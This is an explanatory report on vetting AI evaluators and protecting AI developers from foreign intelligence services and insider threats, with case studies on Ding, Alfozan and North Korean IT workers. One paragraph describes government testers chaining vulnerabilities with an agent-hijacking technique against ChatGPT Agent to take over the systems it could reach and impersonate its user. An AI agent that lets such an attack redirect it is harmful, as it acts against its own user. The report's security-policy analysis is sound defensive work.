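# Vetting AI Evaluators and Guarding AI Projects Against Foreign Intelligence Services

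## Evaluators, insiders and intelligence services

When a company or government vets an AI evaluator, it uses facts about the person to decide whether to trust them with a given kind of access to an advanced AI system. An evaluator is anyone who tests such a system for capabilities, faults or weak safeguards, whether or not the developer employs them. Developers need this testing to find out, preferably before release, whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. But evaluators also learn things that a foreign state would like to know, and some of them handle versions of the model that no customer will ever use. A hostile intelligence service is a foreign state's spying organisation that seeks an AI project's secrets or tries to tamper with its work. It may try to get in by attacking the developer's computers or through people who already have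 authorised access.

### Who tests, and what they may see

Some evaluators are ordinary employees of the developer, such as the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In late 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* described a member of the team launching a thousand copies of a model, each instructed to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. In-house testers work inside the company's own systems and can usually ask the people who trained a model how they made it.

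Contractors and paid red teamers are hired for specific jobs. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes it from expert probing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and report how useful it was. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, which answers every request, including harmful ones. The specialists worked through biological scenarios they had devised and scored how far a novice could get with the model's help. Such a contractor may see only the model's outputs, but the public version would refuse to give them.

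Government institutes ask for more access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says its testers need the helpful-only version of a model as well as the one meant for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). The institute also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers, including about their internal results. The people who test models for a government need not be civil servants. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that Scale AI, a private company, would develop tests jointly with CAISI's predecessor and run them on developers' models.

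Independent assessors are outside organisations that judge a model for themselves. Until recently most of them worked at a distance. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit METR (2026) says it received the final model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working towards an answer), a setup guide, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

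In autumn 2026, some outside evaluators began working inside AI companies. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what these assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: saved versions of models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Apollo Research, one of the four, is sending a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*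 (2026).

### What a foreign service might want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the safeguards around the public product may then become irrelevant. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the commercial value of the weights at potentially billions of dollars. Many outside evaluators never have access to the weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to the model running on machines the developer controls, which does not give them a copy of the model.

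Research methods are easier to carry away, because one person can remember much of the material. They include the model's design, how the developer trained it and the approaches that failed, which are presumably just as useful to a competitor. An intelligence service that obtained them could help its own country's developers build something comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies and that many more cases have probably gone unreported. Outside assessors can hold such material too. In an August account of attacks on its own systems, METR (2026) sorts the company data it works with into four classes, the most sensitive of which covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

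An intelligence service might also want to know a model's weaknesses and test results. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. They combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. Until the developer fixes such a flaw, anyone who obtains the tester's notes could use them to exploit it. UK AISI calls the information that evaluators work with "extremely sensitive" partly because it includes ways to draw out harmful capabilities and remove safeguards.

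Finally, an intelligence service may want to tamper with a model or its test results. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists malicious modification of internal models, along with misuse and theft, among the things an insider could do. Altering a model normally requires access to its training or to the systems that serve it, but altering a test result requires much less access. Developers and governments use evaluations to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, so an evaluator who dropped the worst transcripts, or scored a dangerous answer as useless, could help a flawed model get released. This danger is inferred from how decision-makers use the results; the losses that *Frontier AI Auditing* reports are thefts, not tampering.

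### When the evaluator is the better target

A red teamer may have a model without refusals and a list of the attacks that defeat its safeguards, neither of which an engineer who maintains the developer's billing software would need. OpenAI (2026) confirms that some outside cyber evaluations run with lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying capabilities.

An outside evaluator may also hold the secrets of several developers at once. According to its February account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, which staff use in conversation even when both speakers know which model they mean. Staff also avoid naming the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.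 Developers share this worry, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Their stated concern is rivals, but a spy could also exploit an evaluator's access to several companies.

An evaluator's normal work could hide a spy's activity, because it involves heavy use, odd requests and repeated attempts to make a model misbehave, all of which would look suspicious in most other jobs. In March 2026 a thief took an API key from a server that a METR researcher had set up, after a fault silently disabled its login check. Over three weeks the thief used credits worth about $600,000. METR says nobody noticed sooner because its staff were used to evaluations that consume enormous volumes of text and produce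 strange errors, and because the developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the thief was hunting for exposed keys, so the incident is not evidence of espionage, but the same conditions would also make a spy harder to notice.

METR faced a more deliberate campaign in May. Attackers probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. A tip-off suggested they wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. As far as it could tell, the attackers were criminals, but they had evidently worked out that an evaluator might be a way to get access to the models.

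For some purposes, an ordinary employee is still a better target than an outside evaluator. The clearest example is model weights, which certain engineers can copy but a person with API access cannot. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights made it a priority to reduce the number of people with access to sensitive systems. Most of those people will be staff. Embedded assessors also see less of the organisation than the word "embedded" suggests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an AI safety researcher says that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal messaging system and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves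 each member of the outside teams. Both outlets present these limits as defects in the oversight, and they may well be, but each also reduces what a spy on the team could reach.

Employees also become more useful to an intelligence service over time. An evaluator may leave after four months, whereas staff tend to accumulate access as they change roles and nobody cancels their old permissions. A service that wants model weights, or a lasting position from which to alter models, would therefore do better with an employee. One that wants attack methods, or information about several developers, might prefer an evaluator.

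### Vetting and the checks that resemble it

Vetting assesses whether a person can be trusted. It is easily confused with several other procedures, including identity verification, which establishes that an applicant is the person named on the documents. Vetting depends on identity verification, because a background check on a borrowed name describes somebody else. But an applicant can be who she claims to be and still work for a foreign intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* reports that states are seeking access to American AI technology by recruiting insiders and by applying deceptively for remote jobs, and argues that conventional identity and background checks are unlikely to stop a capable state.

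Hiring for competence establishes whether a person can do the job. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) treats competence as one of four dimensions of trustworthiness, along with benign intentions, integrity and consistency. The dimensions come from work on human staff by Paul Martin, who formerly headed the British government centre that advised on protecting national infrastructure. A technical interview may show that a candidate is very good at breaking safeguards, but it will reveal little about who he intends to share his findings with.

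Surveillance at work records what people do with their access, including which files they open, from which device, and how often. Vetting assesses the person, including matters outside work such as debts or undeclared contacts. METR does both. It vets people through background and reference checks during hiring. For surveillance, it streams logs from most of its platforms to a central system that checks for signs of a hijacked account or unauthorised access. Vetting is most like surveillance when it is continuous, meaning that an employer repeats or automates its checks during employment instead of checking only once at the start.

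### Four kinds of insider

Martin and Mercer define an insider as someone who "betrays" an organisation's trust through conduct that could harm it. "Betrays" fits a spy better than a careless colleague, although their scheme includes people who do harm unwittingly. Here, an insider is a person with authorised access who harms the project, whether on purpose, under pressure or unknowingly.

Martin and Mercer sort known cases by several variables. Three matter most for telling apart the insiders a foreign service can use: whether the person acts deliberately, how far an outsider directs or coerces them, and whether the harmful purpose arose before or after they joined. The examples in the table are invented.

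| Kind | How the person comes to do harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | Joins already working for the service | A service pays for a student's degree in machine learning and tells her to apply to a testing firm. |
| Recruited | Agrees to help, usually after joining | A red teamer passed over for promotion sells his unpublished attack notes to a "consultancy". |
| Coerced | Helps knowingly, under threat | Officers call on an assessor's parents abroad, then ask him for a test report. |
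| Unwitting | Does not know that a service benefits | A contractor explains a model's weak points to a friendly conference organiser who reports to a service. |

Real cases can move from one row to another. A man who gladly took the first payment may hand over the second batch of files because the service threatens to expose him. Insiders with no foreign state behind them, such as an employee who leaks out of anger at a manager, can do the same damage.

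Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. If that is right, most future insiders have no hostile purpose to find when they are checked at hiring. But Martin and Mercer also stress that capable insiders hide what they do, and trained infiltrators are presumably among the hardest to catch, so their true share could be higher than the known cases suggest. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot currently defend against insiders who collaborate with a state's intelligence service.

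### Before trust, during trust, and underneath both

Martin and Mercer offer a simple model of how organisations protect themselves. "Pre-trust measures" come before the decision to trust someone. They include checks on identity, criminal record, education and work history, and possibly a search for serious financial or psychological vulnerabilities and for known associations with hostile parties. "In-trust measures" apply once the person has access. They are monitoring, aftercare, and confidential channels through which colleagues can raise a concern. "Foundations" are capabilities that support the whole system, such as governance and culture.

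Evaluators' practices fit the model fairly well. METR's reference checks are a pre-trust measure. UK AISI divides its staff into groups with named lists and lets each group see only what its role requires, which limits the damage once staff are trusted. METR logs slips and near misses, encourages staff to flag possible lapses and openly recognises those who handle secrets carefully. These habits are part of the foundations, and they work only where people expect to be treated fairly when they admit a mistake.

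One of the principles Martin and Mercer attach to the model is that "Insider risk is dynamic and adaptive", meaning that the adversary watches the defence and changes its behaviour in response. Suppose a developer rejects every applicant with large debts or an unexplained gap in employment. A service that learns of the rule will send someone solvent with an unbroken career, or wait and approach an employee who passed the check years ago. The rule may still be worth having, since it makes getting in harder and may stop a less careful service. But its past success is a poor guide to its future success. Martin and Mercer also concede that there is limited evidence that many established practices in personnel security work at all.

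## How an intelligence service reaches a project through its people

A hostile intelligence service that cannot get its own candidate through a developer's checks may turn to people who have already passed them. It can befriend an employee, offer him a better job or threaten his family. It can also send an applicant under somebody else's name, or steal an honest person's password without ever speaking to him. These routes differ greatly in how much the person knows and in what trace a developer might find.

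### Social approaches

OpenAI's security training includes a story about a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes the scenario, along with the company's warnings about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and people who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Employees at Anthropic and Google have heard similar warnings. This training material shows what the companies fear, but it is not evidence that a service has recruited an AI employee in this way.

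At first, the employee knows only that he has met someone friendly, who asks questions he might answer at a conference. The recruiter could then ask for a small favour, such as a paid opinion on which published safety tests are any good, and later for a document the employee should not share. By then the employee knows he is breaking a rule, although he may still believe his client is an investor or a consultancy. If he has taken money, he has a reason to keep quiet, and the service can use the payment to threaten him. A red teamer is probably easier to approach than most staff, because talking to outsiders about how models fail is a normal part of the job.

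The friendly stage leaves almost nothing in the developer's records because the meetings happen outside work and the messages go to a private phone. The developer's best chance of hearing about them is if the employee mentions an oddly curious acquaintance. Later there may be payments, trips paid for by someone else, or searches through files unrelated to the employee's work.

Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, was convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users associated with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The case shows a state buying access through an employee of an American technology company, although it did not involve AI.

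### Job offers and the case of Linwei Ding

A job offer from abroad is harder to interpret than a secret payment because AI engineers often change employers. The foreign company may want the engineer's skill, his present employer's files, or both, and he may not find out which until late in the hiring talks. Possible warning signs include an undeclared directorship, unexplained travel, or copying many files shortly before he resigns, though an honest engineer who is about to change jobs may show some of them too.

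Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he began moving confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. A 2025 indictment alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, while The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that a jury found he took more than 2,000 pages.

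Around June 2022 Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. He visited it late that year and began joining investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated that November, which cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to replicate and upgrade it. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his Google identity card so that he would appear to be at work.

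Ding's case involves a foreign job offer, but it is a poor example of a company luring an engineer into theft. According to later accounts, he was already copying files when the talks began, and the formal offer came some months afterwards. By contrast, Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), written just after the first indictment, puts the start of the theft in 2021, shortly after the job offer. None of these accounts includes a request from Rongshu to take anything.

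In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or somebody acting for one. The FBI called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI, but a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out that part of the verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence for a rational jury to conclude that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Prosecutors had pointed to his application to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai for attracting talent from overseas, in which he wrote of helping China build world-class computing infrastructure,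 but he applied in late 2023, months after that period.

The trade-secret convictions remained. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a theft he called systematic and brazen. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions do not restore the finding of espionage, because a government can impose them on much less proof than a criminal court requires.

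### The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. People there often discussed unpublished research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer with no authority to attend those meetings, near the room on several dates. Staff found the recorder during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which cites the Financial Times.

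OpenAI said it used its own AI models to work out who had planted the recorder. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan came back to inspect it on 5 October. RMF24's *Podsłuch w sercu OpenAI. Urządzenie ukryto za telewizorem*, which draws on the BBC, adds that the company's security staff found a bag elsewhere in the building the same day, containing his wallet, his documents and a second recorder. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October and OpenAI dismissed him.

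Alfozan is 35, studied at MIT and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He had been a U.S. permanent resident since 2020, had applied for citizenship and had no criminal record. His salary was $385,000 a year, and his initial equity grant was worth $2.2 million. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* takes these details from an 11-page memorandum in which prosecutors asked the court to keep him in jail before trial.

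In the memorandum, prosecutors also say that throughout 2025 and 2026 he exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who told him about a new AI initiative in the kingdom and repeatedly urged him to join it. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) mentions a note headed "Riyadh tasks" that included finding an apartment and a job for his wife. Alfozan was due to begin parental leave and had booked one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October. After his arrest, his wife and baby left without him on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought.

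Accounts differ on when the recording took place. The complaint alleges that he installed the recorder on about 28 September, two days before staff found it. But prosecutors said in a 23 November filing that his personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If so, he had been recording for weeks, and 28 September is only when he installed the recorder that staff found.

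The same filing says he had sorted the audio files by date, renamed them according to their content, and had AI-generated transcripts of some. He appears to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the terms of a confidential partnership between OpenAI and another company. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and include at least one meeting with representatives of a foreign government. Earlier filings alleged that he had asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Prosecutors say he was in contact with the ministry, including the minister, in August and September.

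His lawyers, however, describe him as a tinkerer who was too curious but had no worse purpose. They say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and gave investigators access to his phone. They also say that the military official is his wife's brother-in-law, and that his wife left because of a visa problem and plans to return. ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that explanation and his not-guilty plea in early November.

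The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. It does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or with economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes, or with acting as a foreign agent. In November prosecutors acknowledged that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had done any of these, though a week later one of them told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the government objected in its response that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete.

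On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse remarked that the case at that point involved "no spy story". Alfozan must wear a GPS monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in the district. As of December 2026 he faces only the interception charge, which remains unproven. The trial is set for 20 January, but his lawyers plan to ask for a later date.

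Even if the allegations are true, the case does not show that anybody recruited Alfozan to spy. An object in a room exposed him, rather than the messages from the royal or his interest in going home. The messages, as prosecutors describe them, amount to an ordinary job offer. He had spoken openly of hoping to work in the Saudi technology industry one day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), and many engineers who live abroad could say the same about their own countries.

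### Pressure through relatives

A service can also pressure an employee by threatening relatives whom the developer has never met. Officers might visit the employee's parents and mention a brother's job or a passport renewal, and a relative then phones him to ask for a favour. Unlike the target of a social approach, this employee knows from the start that something is wrong. He may not know whether the threat is real, and he may fear that if he tells his employer, he will lose his job without helping his family.

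In 2024, Axios listed pressure on employees to spy for their authoritarian home countries as a threat to AI developers, but it gave no example. Neither the Ding case nor the Alfozan case is one. Prosecutors treat the plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and child as a sign that Saudi officials might help him flee, and they do not allege that anybody threatened his family. This report has no AI example of such pressure, so the reason to take it seriously is that some governments are able to apply it.

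Such pressure also leaves little useful evidence. The threat may be made in a living room on another continent, while colleagues see a distracted man who travels at short notice and perhaps asks for a report outside his usual work. An employee whose mother was ill could behave the same way. If the developer learns of the pressure in time, it will probably be because the employee told somebody.

### Applicants with false identities

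An applicant who uses a false identity knows about the deception before anyone at the developer has met him, and an accomplice who receives his mail or does his interview for him may know too. His new colleagues don't know about the deception and may like working with him.

The best-documented scheme of this kind is North Korean. In July 2025 a federal court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for her part in it. The Justice Department said she had helped North Korean IT workers posing as Americans get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in over $17 million for her and for North Korea. Employers sent laptops to her home, where she kept them running so that workers connecting from overseas appeared to be in the United States.

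Most of that money came from wages, but some workers have also taken data. In June 2025 the department announced charges over a similar operation that had placed workers at more than 100 US companies. According to the charges, a conspirator abroad accessed files at one of them, a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and the files included export-controlled technical data. The department did not describe the contractor as a developer of frontier models. It identified many of the other employers only by type, such as a Silicon Valley technology company in Chapman's case, so these announcements neither establish nor rule out that a frontier developer was among them.

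This kind of fraud leaves more physical evidence than a friendship does. A new employee may ask for his laptop to be sent to an address that does not match his documents, avoid appearing on camera, or connect through software that lets somebody elsewhere control the machine. A developer can make the fraud much harder by meeting people in person and comparing their faces with their documents. North Korean workers need borrowed names because sanctions make it illegal for American companies to employ them, but an intelligence service with a well-qualified candidate who can lawfully take the job can send her under her own name.

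### Stolen credentials

An intelligence service can also reach a project through an honest evaluator who never meets a spy. A thief who steals her password or API key can act with her permissions, and every request appears under her name. This can happen even if she is careful, as when a software fault led to the theft of METR's API key.

Here the useful traces are technical. The account may connect from a new device or at an hour when its owner is asleep, or request files that her current test does not need. She is often the best person to spot the difference, if someone shows her the account's recent activity. An intelligence service may, however, stay within her usual hours and volume.

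A log records the use of a credential, but the developer has to infer who used it. Ding, a real employee, allegedly had another person use his valid card, so the building's records would have placed him in California while he was in China. Similarly, the detention memorandum alleges that Alfozan researched the recorder through an AI chatbot account in his wife's name. An employer that looked only at his own accounts would have missed this.

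### Espionage, competition and private ventures

These cases, all commonly called espionage, differ in who was meant to benefit. In state espionage, an insider takes secrets for a foreign government. In theft for a competitor, he takes them for another company, often his next employer. In theft for a private venture, he takes them for himself, hoping to build a business on them. The victim may lose the same files in each case.

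Abouammo was convicted of spying for a state. Ding's surviving convictions best fit theft for a private venture, because Zhisuan was his own company and proposed to build what Google had already built. His talks with Rongshu may add an element of theft for a competitor. The government still says he served China's interests, and he plainly hoped for Chinese public money, but a judge found the evidence of intent insufficient.

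American AI companies more often accuse one another of theft. Mint's account of OpenAI's training also mentions a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against an engineer who left for OpenAI, and litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs. Both disputes concern alleged theft for a competitor and involve no foreign state.

Alfozan's case cannot yet be classified. He might have made the recordings for a government, for the job he hoped to take in Riyadh, or, as his lawyers say, for no further purpose. Prosecutors can win without showing that he meant anyone to receive them, because recording other people's private conversations in this way is a crime whoever the recordings are for. Even proof that he made them for a future employer might not show whether they were meant for a competitor or a government, since the two can be much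 the same where a state backs the leading AI company, as Saudi Arabia does with Humain.

The North Korean government benefits from the scheme mainly through the workers' wages, so a worker who writes competent code and steals nothing has still done what it wanted. If he gains access to secrets, the government could also decide to use that access later.

The distinction affects what a developer's checks can look for. Questions about contact with foreign officials would do little to find an engineer who is secretly founding a start-up, whereas a rule on declaring outside work would require him to disclose it or lie. The distinction is less useful for judging how much harm the theft will do, because files taken for a start-up may reach a government later through an investor or a grant application. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that thieves can use AI secrets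 faster than chip designs, because stolen code does not require a factory. That seems right for training methods and software, but much of what Ding took described chips and data centres, which somebody would still have had to build.

### Evaluators in the public cases

None of these cases proves that a foreign service recruited an AI evaluator. Ding worked on computing infrastructure, and Alfozan was on a product team. The May campaign against METR came closest to an attack on evaluators, but it was apparently the work of criminals. The argument that a service would want to recruit an evaluator therefore rests on what evaluators hold and on past cases of states paying to recruit other technology workers.

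That is not very reassuring, because successful spies do not appear in court records, and a developer that caught one might prefer a quiet dismissal to a trial. But the public record does not support confident estimates that spies are common either. Randy Watt, whose firm conducts security assessments for companies, told the Wall Street Journal after the Alfozan arrest that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He may be right that others exist, but one arrest, on a charge that does not mention spying, is not enough to estimate how many.

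## What a background check examines

A background check starts with the applicant's own account. She fills in a form, hands over documents and names referees, and a checker compares what she has written with records that other people keep. Many of the facts that would help most in finding a spy are not in any such record, so the checker has only her word for them.

AI developers disclose little about how they vet people. In April 2026, US senators wrote to nine companies to ask, among other things, how they vet and monitor people with privileged access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The American and British governments publish much more about their own vetting procedures, and a developer can copy parts of these.

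### Identity, history and public records

Checkers first confirm the applicant's identity. She supplies a passport or similar document, and the checker compares the photograph with her face and, if possible, asks the issuer whether the document is genuine. Citizenship or immigration papers then establish her right to work. Both steps are weak if the employer never meets her, because someone using a stolen American identity also appears to have the right to work, as the North Korean scheme showed. Some vendors therefore look for other signs of a false identity. Strider, an American screening company, sells a service that searches applicants' email addresses, phone numbers and job histories for inconsistencies.

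Universities and former employers can confirm degrees and jobs. The UK government's *National security vetting* guidance requires checks on British airport staff to verify at least the preceding five years, including any gaps. A gap may hide a job with a foreign state, or it may be a year spent caring for a parent. Former employers will often confirm little more than dates, and applicants choose their own referees.

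Employers search criminal records more often than they run any other check, according to figures from the screening company HireRight in SHRM's *Accuracy Regains Top Spot as Crucial Factor*. Police and courts supply the data. Civil court records may be more useful for an AI job, since they could show that a previous employer sued the applicant over copied files. But domestic records may omit events abroad, and there is no record of a crime that nobody noticed. Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder, had no criminal record.

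Governments also publish lists of people and organisations under sanctions, which a checker searches for the applicant and, ideally, her past employers and funders. Common names produce false matches, and the lists cover only people and organisations a government has already identified. The US government sanctioned the entities tied to Ding only after his conviction, so a search while he worked at Google would presumably have found nothing.

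### Money, outside work and foreign ties

A credit reference agency can report an applicant's debts and missed payments. For Britain's most sensitive posts, investigators also review her assets, income and spending, including her joint finances with a spouse or partner. These sources can show that she is short of money, but not what she would do to get it. They may also miss cash or an account abroad, and a credit file contains little about someone who has recently moved to the country.

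The checker relies on the applicant's declaration and on company registers and websites to identify outside interests. A checker in California would probably have had to search Chinese sources to learn of the Chinese companies that Ding allegedly hid from Google.

Foreign travel and contacts are even harder to verify. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on how AI companies could check foreign staff, suggests borrowing from US arms-export rules, which cover "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. An employer can ask an applicant about these contacts but cannot check the answers against border records or intelligence files.

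Governments can check applicants against intelligence records. British clearances from the Counter Terrorist Check upwards include a search of the records of the Security Service (MI5). In June 2026 a US presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting among the things they could offer. As Just Security points out, the government could then keep the sensitive intelligence and give the developer only a recommendation. These checks help only if the agency already has information about the applicant.

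### Commercial screening for foreign influence

Private companies try to supply some of this information from public sources. Axios' *A new company lets companies make sure potential employees aren't spies* (2019) described Strider's databases of people's ties to governments when the company launched. These ties ranged from military scholarships to shell groups founded by people connected to individuals who had already been flagged.

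On 19 June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and applicants. PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* attributes this to sources who work directly with the companies. In a summary for the news site Asia Financial, Saxena adds that Strider flags individuals for further screening using data it gathers on foreign agencies' methods, such as Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists and engineers with high pay. Saxena does not name Google or OpenAI as a Strider customer.

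A reviewer then has to work out what a flag means. If the database links an applicant to a scholarship from a military university, the reviewer must first confirm that she received it, not someone with the same name, and then find out what it required of her and whether the connection has ended. A scholarship that ended twelve years ago deserves much less weight than a salary she still receives and has not declared.

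Strider has a commercial interest in persuading employers that ordinary checks are inadequate. Its *Company Access Screening* page describes every new hire, contractor, vendor and visitor as a possible route for losing secrets, and claims that background checks and watchlists miss undisclosed foreign affiliations. Ding's case suggests the claim is plausible, but the page doesn't say how many real ties the product finds or how many of its flags are mistaken. No independent test seems to be public either. Customers will struggle to measure the mistakes themselves, because they can't see how an applicant they turned away would have behaved.

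The closest independent evidence on Strider's accuracy concerns a different AI-aided exercise, a report by Republicans in the US House of Representatives on researchers' ties to China. Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) found that the Republicans' report named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays. The laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also mistook a paper that referred to US military-funded work for a project the military had paid for. These errors show how easily a citation or a shared publication can be mistaken for a tie to China, though they don't measure how often Strider is wrong.

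Such a mistake could affect a person for years. Abigail Coplin, who researches technology and Chinese politics at Vassar College, told the Taipei Times (2022) that a flag would shape someone's career even if they kept their job. Other academics feared that Strider's technology could stigmatise people without their knowledge and "privatize" the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended after several cases against academics collapsed. Strider rejects that description.

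Strider invites personnel departments to use the product to screen candidates within their normal hiring process, but it tells customers in a disclaimer not to use its products for any purpose covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that governs many background reports used in hiring.

### Interviews and the British levels

In an interview, the checker can ask about anything the records left unclear. The applicant may quickly explain a gap, or describe a trip in a way that contradicts her form. A practised liar may seem convincing, so interviewers need documents to check the answers against.

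The British government reserves detailed interviews mainly for its higher levels of vetting. The table compares the four levels most relevant here.

| Level | What it typically allows | Checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | OFFICIAL information; SECRET only exceptionally and under supervision | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Not a formal clearance |
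| Counter Terrorist Check, or Level 1B | Access to people, sites or material that terrorists might target | Baseline checks, security questionnaire, employer's records, spent and unspent convictions, Security Service records | After 10 years (5 for some contractors) |
| Security Check | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET | The checks above, plus credit history; an interview only exceptionally | After 10 years (7 for some contractors) |
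| Developed Vetting | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET | The checks above, plus a full financial review, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | After 7 years |

A "spent" conviction is one that the law usually allows a person to leave undisclosed after a set time. Two enhanced levels of vetting apply to a limited number of posts. The Enhanced Security Check adds a financial review, an internet questionnaire and an interview to the ordinary Security Check. Enhanced Developed Vetting also includes an interview with the applicant's supervisor.

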